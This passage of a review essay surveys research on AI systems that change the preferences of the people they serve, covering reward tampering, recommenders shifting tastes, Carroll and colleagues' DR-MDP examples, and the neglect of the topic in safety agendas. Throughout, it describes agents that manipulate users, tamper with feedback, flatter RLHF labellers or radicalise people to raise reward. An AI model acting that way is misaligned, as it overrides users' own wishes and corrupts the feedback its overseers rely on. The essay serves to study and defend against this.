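Armstrong's rule suits an agent that is learning about fixed preferences, but it goes wrong when the agent has to keep up with preferences that change. Suppose the news assistant knows that its listener prefers local stories today and will prefer politics next month. If it updates its values to match hers, the rule requires it to hold next month's values now, so it plays politics a month early. It can avoid that only by ignoring her change of taste when it comes.

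The ready-meals robot would break the same rule by serving one meal, because this raises the probability that she likes ready meals best from zero to one. To obey the rule, the robot would have to disregard her later requests for more, even though they were sincere. That would protect her from manipulation, but it would also stop the robot from following any taste she had acquired with its help and was glad to have.

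### Wants and mistakes

Paul Christiano's 2015 essay "The easy goal inference problem is still hard" is about rationality, not changing preferences. Christiano argues that even if engineers had unlimited data and could look up what a person would do in any situation, her behaviour alone wouldn't show which of her actions were mistakes. The engineers would still have to decide that to work out what she wants and to serve her better than she serves herself.

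In 2018 Armstrong and Sören Mindermann stated this difficulty as a theorem. They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, the process that turns a person's wants into actions. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$.

Take a woman who has a free hour every evening. She could work on her novel or watch television, and she always watches television. Three explanations fit her behaviour perfectly:

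| Her planner | Reward for television | Reward for writing |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the option with the lower reward | 0 | 1 |
| Picks television whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

An assistant should leave her alone if it accepts the first explanation and hide the remote control if it accepts the second. More observation doesn't help it choose between them, because the same three constructions fit any behaviour in any number of situations.

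Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the second row, even though it looks absurd. Any explanation has to contain the information needed to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each of the three explanations consists of that description plus a line or two of instructions, so all three are close to the minimum length. The true account of a real person, with her particular weaknesses, may well be longer. An observer therefore needs an assumption about what counts as a mistake that doesn't come from her behaviour. Evans and his colleagues supply one in their models of biased planners by specifying the bias beforehand.

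Christiano was not concerned with changing preferences, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem uses one reward function throughout. But the theorem is easy to extend to preferences that change. If the woman writes every evening in January and watches television every evening in June, θ may have changed, or only her planner may have. The same doubt arose over the runner who turned off her alarm. Anyone who stops assuming fixed preferences therefore needs further assumptions to tell a change of mind from a lapse. That is a practical argument for keeping θ fixed, although Armstrong and Mindermann did not make it.

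### Russell's *Human Compatible*

Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* addresses influence directly. It proposes three principles, which Hibbard quotes: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

The principles on their own do not say which preferences count if a person's preferences change, so they do not rule out the ready-meals robot. Russell was aware of this danger, and Carroll and colleagues cite his book for it. According to Hibbard, Russell also warns against the temptation to use AI to engineer human preferences. That is a different danger, because people decide to change what other people want, and a perfectly obedient machine would help them.

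Hibbard found much of his own design in the book and took the agreement as "a form of vindication". The shared ideas included a suggestion that people might watch films of possible future lives and say which they prefer. A viewer would judge such a film by the preferences she has now, much as Hibbard's modelled violinist does, though Hibbard says he would rather let her explore the future than watch it.

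Russell had also helped design the original assistance game three years earlier. θ cannot change in that model, so his warning, which he gave in prose, applied to it. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, set out the argument about easier preferences and credited it to his book and a 2022 paper, although Hibbard had published it, with a formula, in 2012.

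## Formal models that let the AI change the human's reward

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues studied agents that can increase their reward by interfering with how it is determined. Such an agent could rewrite the code of its reward function. If that function is a model trained on users' judgments, the agent could also influence the users, which is called feedback tampering.

*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes the problem with two sets of parameters. $\Theta^R_t$ determines the reward function in use at time $t$, and $\Theta^R_*$ determines the one the designers intended. In the survey's example, an agent moves around a grid where one square holds a reward parameter that flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands there. Suppose the parameter is the reward for each rock the agent collects, and the designers set it to −1 because they want the rocks left alone. An agent that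 steps on the square and then collects 20 rocks earns 20 under the changed reward function, but −20 under the intended one.

Only the implemented parameters have a time subscript, while the intended parameters $\Theta^R_*$, which represent what the person wants, never change. An agent that flatters a user into praising a bad answer has tampered with her feedback, because the answer is still bad according to $\Theta^R_*$. But if a robot gives a woman a lasting taste for ready meals, her later requests can only count as corrupted feedback, because the model cannot represent a change in what she wants.

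Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with causal influence diagrams, which draw an arrow from each cause to its effects and include the agent's decisions and its reward. The agent has an incentive to control users' feedback if doing so can raise its reward. Their proposed remedies remove an arrow from the path that leads from the agent's decisions through the feedback to its reward. One remedy, which Leike and colleagues had also mentioned, is to have the agent score its plans with its current reward function. Even with these remedies, the agent may change the users by accident.

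### Learners that change their own users

A system can also raise its score by changing who its users are. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms whose own predictions or behaviour change the data they later receive. A news site can get more clicks by learning what its readers like, by driving away readers who are hard to please, or by making those who stay more predictable. The site's designers intended only the first method, and Krueger and colleagues want the incentive for the other two to stay hidden from the learner.

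They built a simple test for this, modelled on the prisoner's dilemma. At every step the agent chooses between two actions, one that gives more reward immediately and one that raises the reward at the next step. The designers train the agent to maximize only the present step's reward, so it should always choose the first. In an example with invented numbers, the first action adds 1 to the present reward and the second adds 3 to the next one. An agent that keeps choosing the second action averages 3 a step instead of 1, but only by exploiting an effect on the future that its designers meant it to ignore.

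Some agents failed the test after Krueger and colleagues added meta-learning, an outer process that adjusts how the agents learn. In their version, several agents train side by side, and copies of the better ones periodically replace the worse ones. The outer process compares rewards collected over many steps, so agents that invest in the future tend to survive, even though each agent's own training does not count future rewards. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, also sometimes failed. The agents passed when the researchers kept moving them between copies of the environment, so that a different agent received the benefit of each investment.

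Strong meta-learners likewise improved their performance in a simulated recommender system partly by changing the users. The simulation is too simple to show how often this happens on real websites. The test is more informative because it shows that telling an agent to ignore the future may not work if another part of the training process rewards long-term results. RLHF for language models relies on a similar protection when it treats each reply as a complete task.

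### Why recommenders met the problem first

A video recommender gets its rewards from the clicks of its own users, whose tastes its earlier recommendations may have changed, whereas the contractors who rank a chatbot's replies may never use the chatbot. The recommender also has a record of what it showed each user and how they responded, so researchers can look for changes over time.

Companies also had a commercial reason to make their recommenders plan ahead, because misleading headlines get clicks now but make users trust the site less later. Carroll and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on changing rewards, report that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Counting future clicks reduces a recommender's incentive to mislead users, but it may also create an incentive to change what they will want to click on.

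A recommender that picks one video at a time can still learn to optimize for long-term results. Carroll and colleagues describe YouTube in 2016 as choosing each video by how long it predicted the user would keep watching in that session. That forecast depends on what the user will want after the video and on what the system will recommend next. If the forecasts are accurate and engineers retrain them on the results enough times, the system approaches the best long-term policy. In practice, forecasts have errors and users also change for other reasons, so the result is stronger evidence that it is hard to tell whether a recommender optimizes only for the short term than it is evidence about how real recommenders behave.

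### Estimating and penalising changes in taste

A company that wants to avoid changing its users' tastes needs to forecast how those users would respond to a recommender before releasing it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model to do this from users' past interactions. Tastes can't be observed directly, so the model infers them from each user's history. For this, the researchers assumed that people are more likely to choose an item the more they like it, as in Rust's model of Harold Zurcher. They also assumed that different people's tastes change by the same rules, so the model can learn how one person might respond from what happened to others.

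The researchers then trained two kinds of recommender on the model's forecasts. One maximised only engagement. The other also lost reward for recommendations that the user would have disliked with her original tastes, or with the tastes she would have developed under a recommender that picked at random. The random recommender represented no influence on her tastes.

They tested both on simulated users whose true tastes they knew:

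| Whose tastes score the recommendations | Engagement alone | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes at the time | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| Her original tastes | −1.24 | 5.61 |
| Her tastes under a random recommender | −1.83 | 4.43 |

The recommender trained on engagement alone changed users' preferences, so that they liked choices they would have disliked before. The penalty removed most of this disagreement between their old and new preferences, but reduced engagement by about 14%.

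Some improvement in the last two rows is expected because the penalty rewards exactly those scores. The small loss of engagement is more useful to know, although it was measured with simulated users and might be much larger for real ones.

The forecasts also understated the harm from influence. For a recommender trained on engagement alone with full knowledge of the simulated users, the model predicted a score of 1.28 by the users' original tastes, but the true figure was −0.08. By the tastes they would have had under the random recommender, it predicted 2.05, but the true figure was −1.09. It still correctly ranked the penalised recommender higher on both measures. A company might therefore be able to use such a model to choose between two recommenders, but relying on it to decide whether either was acceptable would be risky.

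### The dynamic reward MDP

The penalty treats two sets of tastes as worth protecting, but a designer could have chosen others. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues proposed a model for comparing such choices, the dynamic reward MDP or DR-MDP:

$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t),R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\rangle.$$

$S$ is the set of states, $A$ is the set of the AI's actions, and the transition function $\mathcal{T}$ describes how the world and the person change together. The set $\Theta$ contains the person's possible preferences, each with its own reward function $R_\theta$.

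Any of these reward functions can score any step, including steps at which the person has a different θ. This matters because people have opinions about situations in which their preferences would be different. For example, a sober person can object to being sold alcohol later that night, even though she will want it by then.

A policy is optimal for a given θ if no other policy has a higher expected total reward under $R_\theta$. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal for every θ the person could reach. The designer then has to choose a rule, $U(\xi)$, that scores a whole course of events ξ, including the changes in θ. $U$ creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best under $U$ influences the person, meaning it makes her θ develop differently than it would have under inaction.

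Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them puts him in an influenced state where he wants more. Doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His rewards are:

| Bob's state | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

(The appendix lists these figures for another example, about a personal trainer, which it describes as mathematically identical.)

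Under real-time reward, each step counts by Bob's preferences at that step. He starts in his natural state, so the first conspiracy theory scores −100 and every later one scores +100:

| Number of steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total from always showing them | −100 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Total from doing nothing | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

With one or two steps, the system does best to leave Bob alone. From three steps on, it does best to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, although he strongly objects at the start. (A table in the appendix classes this influence as optimal at every horizon, which does not fit these figures.)

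Carroll and colleagues prove that the pattern extends beyond Bob's case. Their theorem covers a person with two possible reward functions, where the change between them is permanent and nothing happens by chance. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, influence is optimal for any sufficiently long horizon, because the loss from making the change is fixed while the gain grows with every step. For the news listener with a taste for local stories, the assistant loses 4 on the first morning (a reward of 1 instead of 5) and gains 3 on every later morning. Without discounting, it does better by changing her taste if it plans for at least three mornings.

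A shorter horizon prevents some influence but not all. Clickbait raises the system's reward immediately and lowers it only later, so a system that optimizes one step ahead will serve it, though a longer horizon may prevent this. Carroll and colleagues construct a case where influence is the best policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps but not for shorter or longer ones. Changing the horizon to stop one kind of influence may therefore make another kind optimal.

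### Present, initial and final preferences

Scoring by Bob's preferences at the time is only one possibility. Over three steps, the totals are:

| Preferences that score every step | Always show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at that step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| His initial ones | −300 | 30 |
| His final ones | 300 | 30 |

Optimizing for initial preferences protects Bob here, as it did the woman in the two-dinners example, but only because he starts in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, its best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he somehow recovered, the system would draw him back in against his new wishes, because it would still be optimizing for his old ones. Periodic retraining would not necessarily help, because a person the system has kept in the influenced state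 will ask to stay there.

Even when a system is always scored by a person's initial preferences, it can have an incentive to change that person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life and value each further step at −10. The policy that scores best by his initial preferences is to make him a poet and keep him at it.

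Another of their examples has the same structure. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. His assistant can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so that he drinks the two he originally wanted. This outcome gets a perfect score of 0 under his initial preferences but −5 under his new ones, because he is worried and still falls short of his target.

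These cases limit what Hibbard's 2012 formula can achieve. An AI that scores outcomes by people's present values gains nothing by making them easier to satisfy, but changing someone's values may still be the only way to bring about something she values now.

Final preferences allow the most influence. The system scores higher by showing Bob a conspiracy theory, even if there is only one step, because its score depends on his preferences afterwards and ignores his original objection. The usual argument for final preferences is that people judge better in hindsight, which is often true when nobody has influenced their judgment.

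In one cooking game, opposite scoring rules can lead a robot to interfere with a human in similar ways. The two earn points by putting onions in pots and delivering finished soups on plates, and doing either job makes the human like it more. If she starts out liking only the plates, putting one onion in a pot moves θ, the weight on onions, from 0 to 0.5. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so she can get more reward from liking onions than from liking plates. A robot that maximises real-time or final reward may therefore block the plates until she starts on the onions. A robot that maximises initial reward may keep her from touching onions so that she doesn't come to like them.

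### Why RLHF resembles final-reward scoring

Carroll and colleagues compare the standard method of training language models to final-reward scoring because people judge a reply after they have read it. They treat each token (a word or part of a word) as a step. The reply may change the labeller's view of the question as she reads, and her final view determines the score. Flattery and a confident tone can therefore raise the score by changing the labeller. This is close to feedback tampering, except that θ now represents the labeller's own changing state and there is no fixed $\Theta^R_*$ underlying it.

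The comparison needs several simplifications, such as assuming that each labeller begins every reply in the same state. Carroll and colleagues admit that it also stretches the idea of preference change. A labeller persuaded by a confident tone has probably changed her mind about the facts, not about what she wants.

Whether RLHF looks short-sighted also depends on what counts as a step. If a step is a whole reply, it does, because training ignores everything that happens after that reply. A system that collected a rating after every turn and maximised the total over a conversation would resemble real-time scoring, and Carroll and colleagues would class it with recommender systems.

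A training method can be matched to one of these rules only under favourable assumptions, namely that the recorded state reveals the person's θ, that everyone's θ changes in the same way, and that training covers the situations that come up later. Otherwise, the learned reward mixes the preferences of different people at different times, and the method maximises a combination that no one may ever have held. The comparison is therefore best taken as a rough guide to the incentives a method creates.

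### Five other ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues examine eight objectives in all. These are the remaining five:

| Objective | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had at that step without the AI | Can still favour influence, as with the unhappy poet |
| Constrained real-time | Uses real-time scoring but allows only policies that leave the development of θ unchanged | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
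| Myopic | Considers only the next step | Still rewards clickbait and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged | Scores everything by one chosen set of preferences | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Allows only policies that every reachable set of preferences rates at least as highly as inaction | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

The penalty in the recommender study by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues partly follows the natural-shifts idea. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is a privileged objective, though it would use the preferences of an idealised person nobody could become.

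ParetoUD (the "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability) permits influence that all the person's possible selves would accept, unlike attempts to prevent influence altogether. The system may not choose a qualifying policy if another qualifying policy is at least as good under every set of preferences and better under at least one. For example, suppose someone can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and so does neither. Once in either career, she would be glad she had chosen it, and all her possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore lets an assistant encourage her in either direction.

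This is close to a test that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed for nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice to steer what another person chooses. A nudge passes if the person being nudged judges it beneficial both before and after. The same test would probably permit much of what good teachers and therapists do.

ParetoUD requires inaction in Bob's case, because showing him conspiracy theories scores −300 over three steps by his natural preferences. That seems right, but the rule also lets the preferences a person would have in any reachable state rule out an action. If she could become bitter enough to resent all help, an assistant would have to withhold help that she would welcome in every other state. A designer could exclude the bitter state from $\Theta$, but would then be making the kind of judgment that the rule was meant to avoid.

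### Why adding θ to the state leaves the choice open

As with the news listener, a modeller can turn any of these problems back into an ordinary MDP by making θ part of the state, but there are several ways to write the new reward function.

If the modeller sets the reward at each step to $R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t)$, the system maximises real-time reward. If the state also stores the person's original preferences, she can use $R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t)$ instead, and the system maximises initial reward. For final reward, she can store the whole history in the state, set the reward to zero until the last step, and then score everything by the person's final preferences. All three are valid MDPs with fixed reward functions, but their optimal actions differ in Bob's case, and the mathematics of MDPs gives no reason to prefer one of them.

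One could object that the first version is the natural reading, since it evaluates each moment by the wishes of the person living through it. Carroll and colleagues answer with another example:

| Preferences | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 |
| Changed | 25 | 20 |

Influence gives the person the changed preferences, and inaction restores the original ones. Under either set, she values inaction 5 more than influence. Inaction for all three steps earns 15, while influencing her twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A system that maximises real-time reward, which scores each step by the preferences she has at that step, therefore influences her even though she would prefer inaction under both sets of preferences.

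A defender of real-time reward could reply that the higher numbers mean she is better off with the changed preferences. That reply requires a common scale, on which a 20 from one version of her means more satisfaction than a 5 from another. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether to accept such comparisons. Reward learning alone doesn't establish a common scale, because adding 20 to every reward in the second row wouldn't change her choices between the two actions.

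The personal-trainer example makes the difficulty clearer. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes at the time, but once she has energy she wants more nudges, even for times when she will be tired. When she is tired, her reward is 10 for inaction and −100 for a nudge; when she is energised, it is −100 for inaction and 100 for a nudge. The rewards and transitions are the same as in Bob's example.

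Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but would not want the system to recruit Bob. No formula that uses only states, transitions and rewards can produce both judgments, because the two cases are identical in all three. A designer could add information, such as whether the system lied or whether the person had asked for help with her habits, but someone would first have to decide which facts make influence acceptable.

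### How strong the conclusion is

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk causing unwanted influence or are too cautious to be very useful. Their examples justify a modest version of this conclusion. One counterexample is enough to show that an objective is not safe everywhere, but it does not show how often or how badly the objective would fail in practice. The survey also does not rule out a better objective beyond these eight, and Carroll and colleagues claim only that a straightforward solution may not exist.

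The matching cases of Bob and Diana are a stronger argument because they apply to any formula that uses the same information. But the argument depends on the reader's moral judgments about them. Someone who thinks the trainer should respect Diana's wish to be left alone can use one rule for both cases. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts on which policies are acceptable are open to dispute, and they mark several as hard to assess.

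The outcome also depends on the size of the numbers. If Bob valued the first conspiracy theory at −1,000 instead of −100, the AI would leave him alone under real-time scoring for any horizon of up to twelve steps. Asking both Bob and the conspiracy theorist he might become to take account of the future would not settle the matter, because if Bob gave an even larger negative number out of concern for the rest of his life, the conspiracy theorist could raise his own figures in response.

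These are toy examples, with a handful of states and no data from real people. Evidence from more realistic systems is beginning to appear. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024), for example, describes experiments on chatbots trained to get a thumbs-up from users, although those users were simulated. Such experiments can test whether incentives to influence users arise in practice, but they cannot determine which of a person's preferences should count.

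The analysis also assumes that the designer knows all the person's possible reward functions and how the AI would change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because choosing between objectives remains difficult even with perfect knowledge. They are right about the moral question, but engineers also lack that knowledge, and the objectives that best protect against influence require the most of it. Constrained real-time reward requires a forecast of how the person would change under every policy, and ParetoUD requires a list of every reward function she could come to have, while an ordinary recommender needs only her clicks.

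Finally, the definition of influence and several of the objectives depend on what would happen if the AI did nothing. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues take honest news as the default and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. If the default were clickbait, a site that served honest news would count as the one influencing its readers.

### The decision that constant preferences had avoided

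If θ never changes, most of these disagreements disappear. The person's initial, present and final preferences are the same, so the three scoring rules become one:

$$\sum_tR_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t)=\sum_tR_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t)=\sum_tR_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t).$$

If a person's preferences cannot change, only one θ is reachable. Her preferences are then the same as they would have been without the AI, and every policy satisfies the constraint against influence. A privileged objective can only choose that θ, and ParetoUD selects the policy that scores highest under it. Seven of the eight objectives therefore recommend the same policies as an ordinary MDP. The eighth, the myopic objective, differs only because it ignores later steps.

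This helps explain how researchers could work on reward learning for so long without saying which of a person's preferences they meant. Ng and Russell's formulas, the original assistance game and the 2017 reward model each contain one reward function, so researchers didn't have to choose between several. Assuming constant preferences made the mathematics easier and let designers avoid a moral decision about whose judgment should prevail when a person disagrees with her earlier or later self.

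They still made that decision whenever they applied the methods to people whose preferences change. A team that trains a recommender on clicks, for example, scores each recommendation by the user's tastes at the time. The choice probably looked like a practical question about how to collect data.

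## Why preference change stayed off research agendas

According to Carroll and colleagues, earlier researchers made only limited attempts to drop the assumption of fixed preferences, partly because they lacked a clear formal language for doing so. That is at best part of the explanation, since Hibbard had formalized the problem in 2012 and anyone could add θ to the state of an ordinary MDP. Research agendas provide more evidence, because their writers have to explain which problems deserve attention and why.

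### Five problems for a cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set out five problems they considered "ready for experimentation today" and illustrated each with a robot that cleans an office. The right-hand column below, which is not from the paper, gives one way a change in someone's preferences could have come under each problem.

| Problem | Their example | A version with changing preferences |
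|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker | It changes the office workers' tastes in the course of its job |
| Reward hacking | It disables its vision so that it finds no messes | It gets the workers used to mess, so that they rate it highly |
| Scalable oversight | It can't ask about every object before throwing it out | It asks once and relies on the answer for years |
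| Safe exploration | It puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet | It tries something that changes a worker's tastes for good |
| Distributional shift | It uses harsh factory cleaning materials in an office | It does what the workers wanted before they changed their minds |

Amodei and colleagues discuss none of these versions, and none of their suggested experiments involves a person whose preferences change. They do warn that if a human supplies the reward, the agent may have a reason to coerce or harm her to get more of it. One defence they suggest, variable indifference, would let an agent pursue reward without trying to manipulate human behaviour. Another, reward pretraining, uses a fixed reward function as a safety measure. The system learns the function beforehand and then stops, so the agent can't influence it, but they admit that this also prevents the system from learning anything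 more about the reward.

The closest "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" comes to discussing a person whose wants change is an analogy. The paper suggests that an agent that plans ahead could lose reward for planning to replace its reward function, much as a person might enjoy an addictive drug once she took it but not want to become an addict. It mentions her change of taste only to explain the change in the agent's reward function.

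Amodei and colleagues' ideas about side effects would have transferred to people fairly easily. A simple way to stop a robot breaking things is to penalise any difference between the office now and the office at the start. But the robot would then resist every other change, including those that people make. A better penalty compares the office with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, though Amodei and colleagues point out that doing nothing is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not being passive. If we apply these penalties to a worker's tastes instead of the office, the first produces reward lock-in. The second is close to the definition of influence that Carroll and colleagues gave eight years later, and has the same difficulty in defining inaction.

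Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising an agent's potential for influence. They looked at empowerment, which measures in bits how precisely an agent's actions control what happens next. It doesn't account for the size of an effect, so a button that cuts off power to a million houses counts as only one bit. A robot that can either give a woman a lasting taste for ready meals or leave her as she is would also have only one bit of control over her tastes.

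The mathematics of distributional shift comes closer still. Let $x$ be an input and $y$ the correct output, and suppose a system trains on data with distribution $p_0$ and later meets data with distribution $p^*$. A common approach assumes that only the inputs change:

$$p_0(y\mid x)=p^*(y\mid x).$$

When the mix of inputs changes after release, engineers can correct for it by giving each training example the weight $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, the input's probability after release divided by its probability in training. This correction assumes that $p^*(y|x) = p_0(y|x)$. In a reward model, $x$ is a pair of replies and $y$ is a person's choice between them, so for one person the equation means that her preferences stay the same. Suppose 10% of her training comparisons concern medical advice, but half of her questions after release do. Each medical comparison gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. If she has since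 changed her mind about how blunt medical advice should be, the correction makes the model follow her old view more closely.

Amodei and colleagues describe the assumption that the link between inputs and correct outputs stays fixed as very strong and untestable. It is easier to test for preferences, since one could ask the person again. The paper mentions concept drift, the usual term for a change in that link, but sets it aside for simplicity.

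### What later agendas selected for

Leike and colleagues' 2018 agenda also leaves preference change off its list of challenges. The two lists are not independent evidence of a blind spot, because some of the same people worked on both. David Krueger, for instance, commented on the first and co-wrote the second.

In the research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examine 29 research directions for their potential to help prevent human extinction. They chose extinction over a broader range of catastrophes because it is relatively concrete and people broadly agree that it matters. A gradual change in what people want is harder to define, and people would disagree about whether it was bad.

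"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" lists preference learning as its sixth research direction, under instruction, meaning the ways a person can tell an AI system what to do. It treats an AI's influence on people as a source of power. An AI with enough "social acumen" might manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, which would be dangerous whether or not it changed what anyone wants.

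Hendrycks and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, rated problems on three factors that affect how much good additional research is likely to do. They warned that some problems would be decisive if solved but are infeasible. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, note that this agenda took a wider view of safety than the 2016 one, adding topics such as monitoring and cybersecurity. But even on an agenda with a wide scope, a problem rates poorly on feasibility if nobody can say what a solution would look like.

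By 2024, research agendas had become very long. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) contains more than 200 research questions under 18 challenges. A question's inclusion in a list that long is weak evidence that anyone is working on it. The evidence that preference change was neglected is strongest for the short lists of 2016 and 2018, because their authors had to choose what to include.

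### Did they know?

Ignorance is unlikely to explain why preference change stayed off research agendas. Stuart Russell posed the question behind IRL in 1998, co-wrote the first algorithms for it in 2000, warned about influence on preferences in a popular book in 2019, and co-wrote the DR-MDP paper in 2024. This does not show what he thought about changing preferences in 2000, when the aim was often to learn from an expert with settled habits. But it does show that one of the field's founders knew about the problem at least five years before the DR-MDP paper.

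The people who knew about changing preferences often wrote the surveys too. Amodei and colleagues cited Dewey's paper on value learning and Armstrong's on agents that influence what they learn. Krueger published both ARCHES and the study of hidden incentives to change users in 2020. Micah Carroll, Anand Siththaranjan and Anca Dragan helped write *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), and a year later they were three of the five people who wrote the DR-MDP paper. Russell and Stephen Casper are among the many contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues).

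### Nothing to score

The experiments Amodei and colleagues proposed all have measurable results. A researcher can count broken vases, or check whether a speech system detects its own transcription errors. To study oversight, they suggested showing an agent its reward on a random 10% of its attempts and then scoring it on all of them. This test works because the true reward exists and stays the same whatever the agent does.

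There is no such score for preference change. The numbers in Bob's and Diana's cases are identical, so a benchmark built on them would have to give the same score to the system that recruits Bob and the trainer that nudges Diana.

Even detecting preference change can be difficult. *The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems* (2022) points out that when a system learns repeatedly from its users, its predictions may improve because it has learned about them, because they have changed, or because it has taught them to behave in a way that raises its score.

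This explains why nobody could claim to have solved the problem, but not why so few people studied it. Krueger and his colleagues later built a simple test of whether a learner exploits its effect on future data, and it needed only what was already available in 2016. Carroll and Dragan's study of recommenders used simulated users, so it could measure how far the users' tastes moved. Researchers can measure influence without agreeing on whether it is bad, provided they choose a baseline.

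### Noise, bias and tampering

Another explanation is that researchers did study changing preferences, but under other names. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Some time later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

A researcher who thinks in terms of noise would treat one of Alice's two requests as an error and collect more data. One who thinks in terms of bias would probably call the second request a lapse of willpower and have the assistant refuse. One who thinks in terms of tampering would ask what the assistant had done to her between the two requests. All three assume that Alice has one set of preferences throughout, so none of them considers that she may have thought it over and changed her mind.

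Theory gives some support for treating preference change as bias. Carroll and colleagues note that methods for finding a person's true preferences behind her inconsistent choices could be applied to all preference change if it were regarded as bias. Some philosophers have argued that changing one's preferences is itself irrational, though others dispute this. The standard choice formula also models some choices as errors.

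The tampering label came from research on agents that learn their reward function while maximising it. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) warn that such an agent may deliberately manipulate what it learns, for example through the feedback tampering that Everitt and Hutter had analysed. Armstrong and colleagues want the learning process to be "unriggable", so that the agent cannot steer it towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

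This language doesn't fit Alice's case, just as it didn't fit that of the woman with the ready meals. In one version of Carroll and colleagues' example, the assistant has learned in training that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly without guilt, and her feedback is honest because she really is satisfied.

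A forum post, *On Preference Manipulation in Reward Learning Processes*, shows how the label "reward tampering" can discourage further work on preference change. The writer calls influence on preferences a special case of reward tampering and believes that the AI safety community already knows about it, but has "not seen a lot of writing about it". One post is weak evidence about a whole community, but people would understandably write little about a problem they considered known and part of a larger one.

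As a remedy, the post suggests that when material might change a person, the AI's builders show it to a model of her instead and ask her to judge the result. If the model became radicalised, she could reject the change without watching the extremist videos herself. The post concedes that these checks would slow training considerably and may not be feasible for methods like CIRL, where the person and the AI interact often. The larger difficulty, which Hibbard's design also had, is that she judges the change by her present preferences.

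Although the label was a hindrance, the research on tampering helped Carroll and colleagues, who broadened its definitions of an influence incentive.

### A question for philosophers, and a small danger

Amodei and colleagues describe their own work as the empirical study of practical problems, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's as being at "a more philosophical level". Leike and colleagues likewise set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow. This division of labour made sense because an expert in reinforcement learning has no special authority to choose between a person's earlier and later preferences.

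But only part of the subject is philosophical. How fast people's preferences change, and how much a given system changes them, are empirical questions. Philosophers had also been working on the philosophical part for decades, and Carroll and colleagues draw on Parfit's 1984 book and Pettigrew's from 2019. So this explanation accounts for why engineers avoided the question of which preferences should count, but not why they didn't measure preference change.

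Preference change also looked less dangerous than other failures. Amodei and colleagues argued that systems that only make recommendations to people typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm", unlike those that directly control, for example, industrial processes. On that view, a cleaning robot deserves attention before a recommender system. Yet AI systems can change what people want mainly through recommendations and conversation.

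This probably explains the 2016 list better than any other reason. It fits the paper's examples, nearly all of which involve physical damage or a faulty measurement. The paper does mention an advertising algorithm that affects people through what it shows them, displaying popular advertisements in larger type and so making them more popular. But Amodei and colleagues treat this as a fault in using clicks to measure usefulness, and do not ask whether the people who click have changed.

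### The case for starting with fixed preferences

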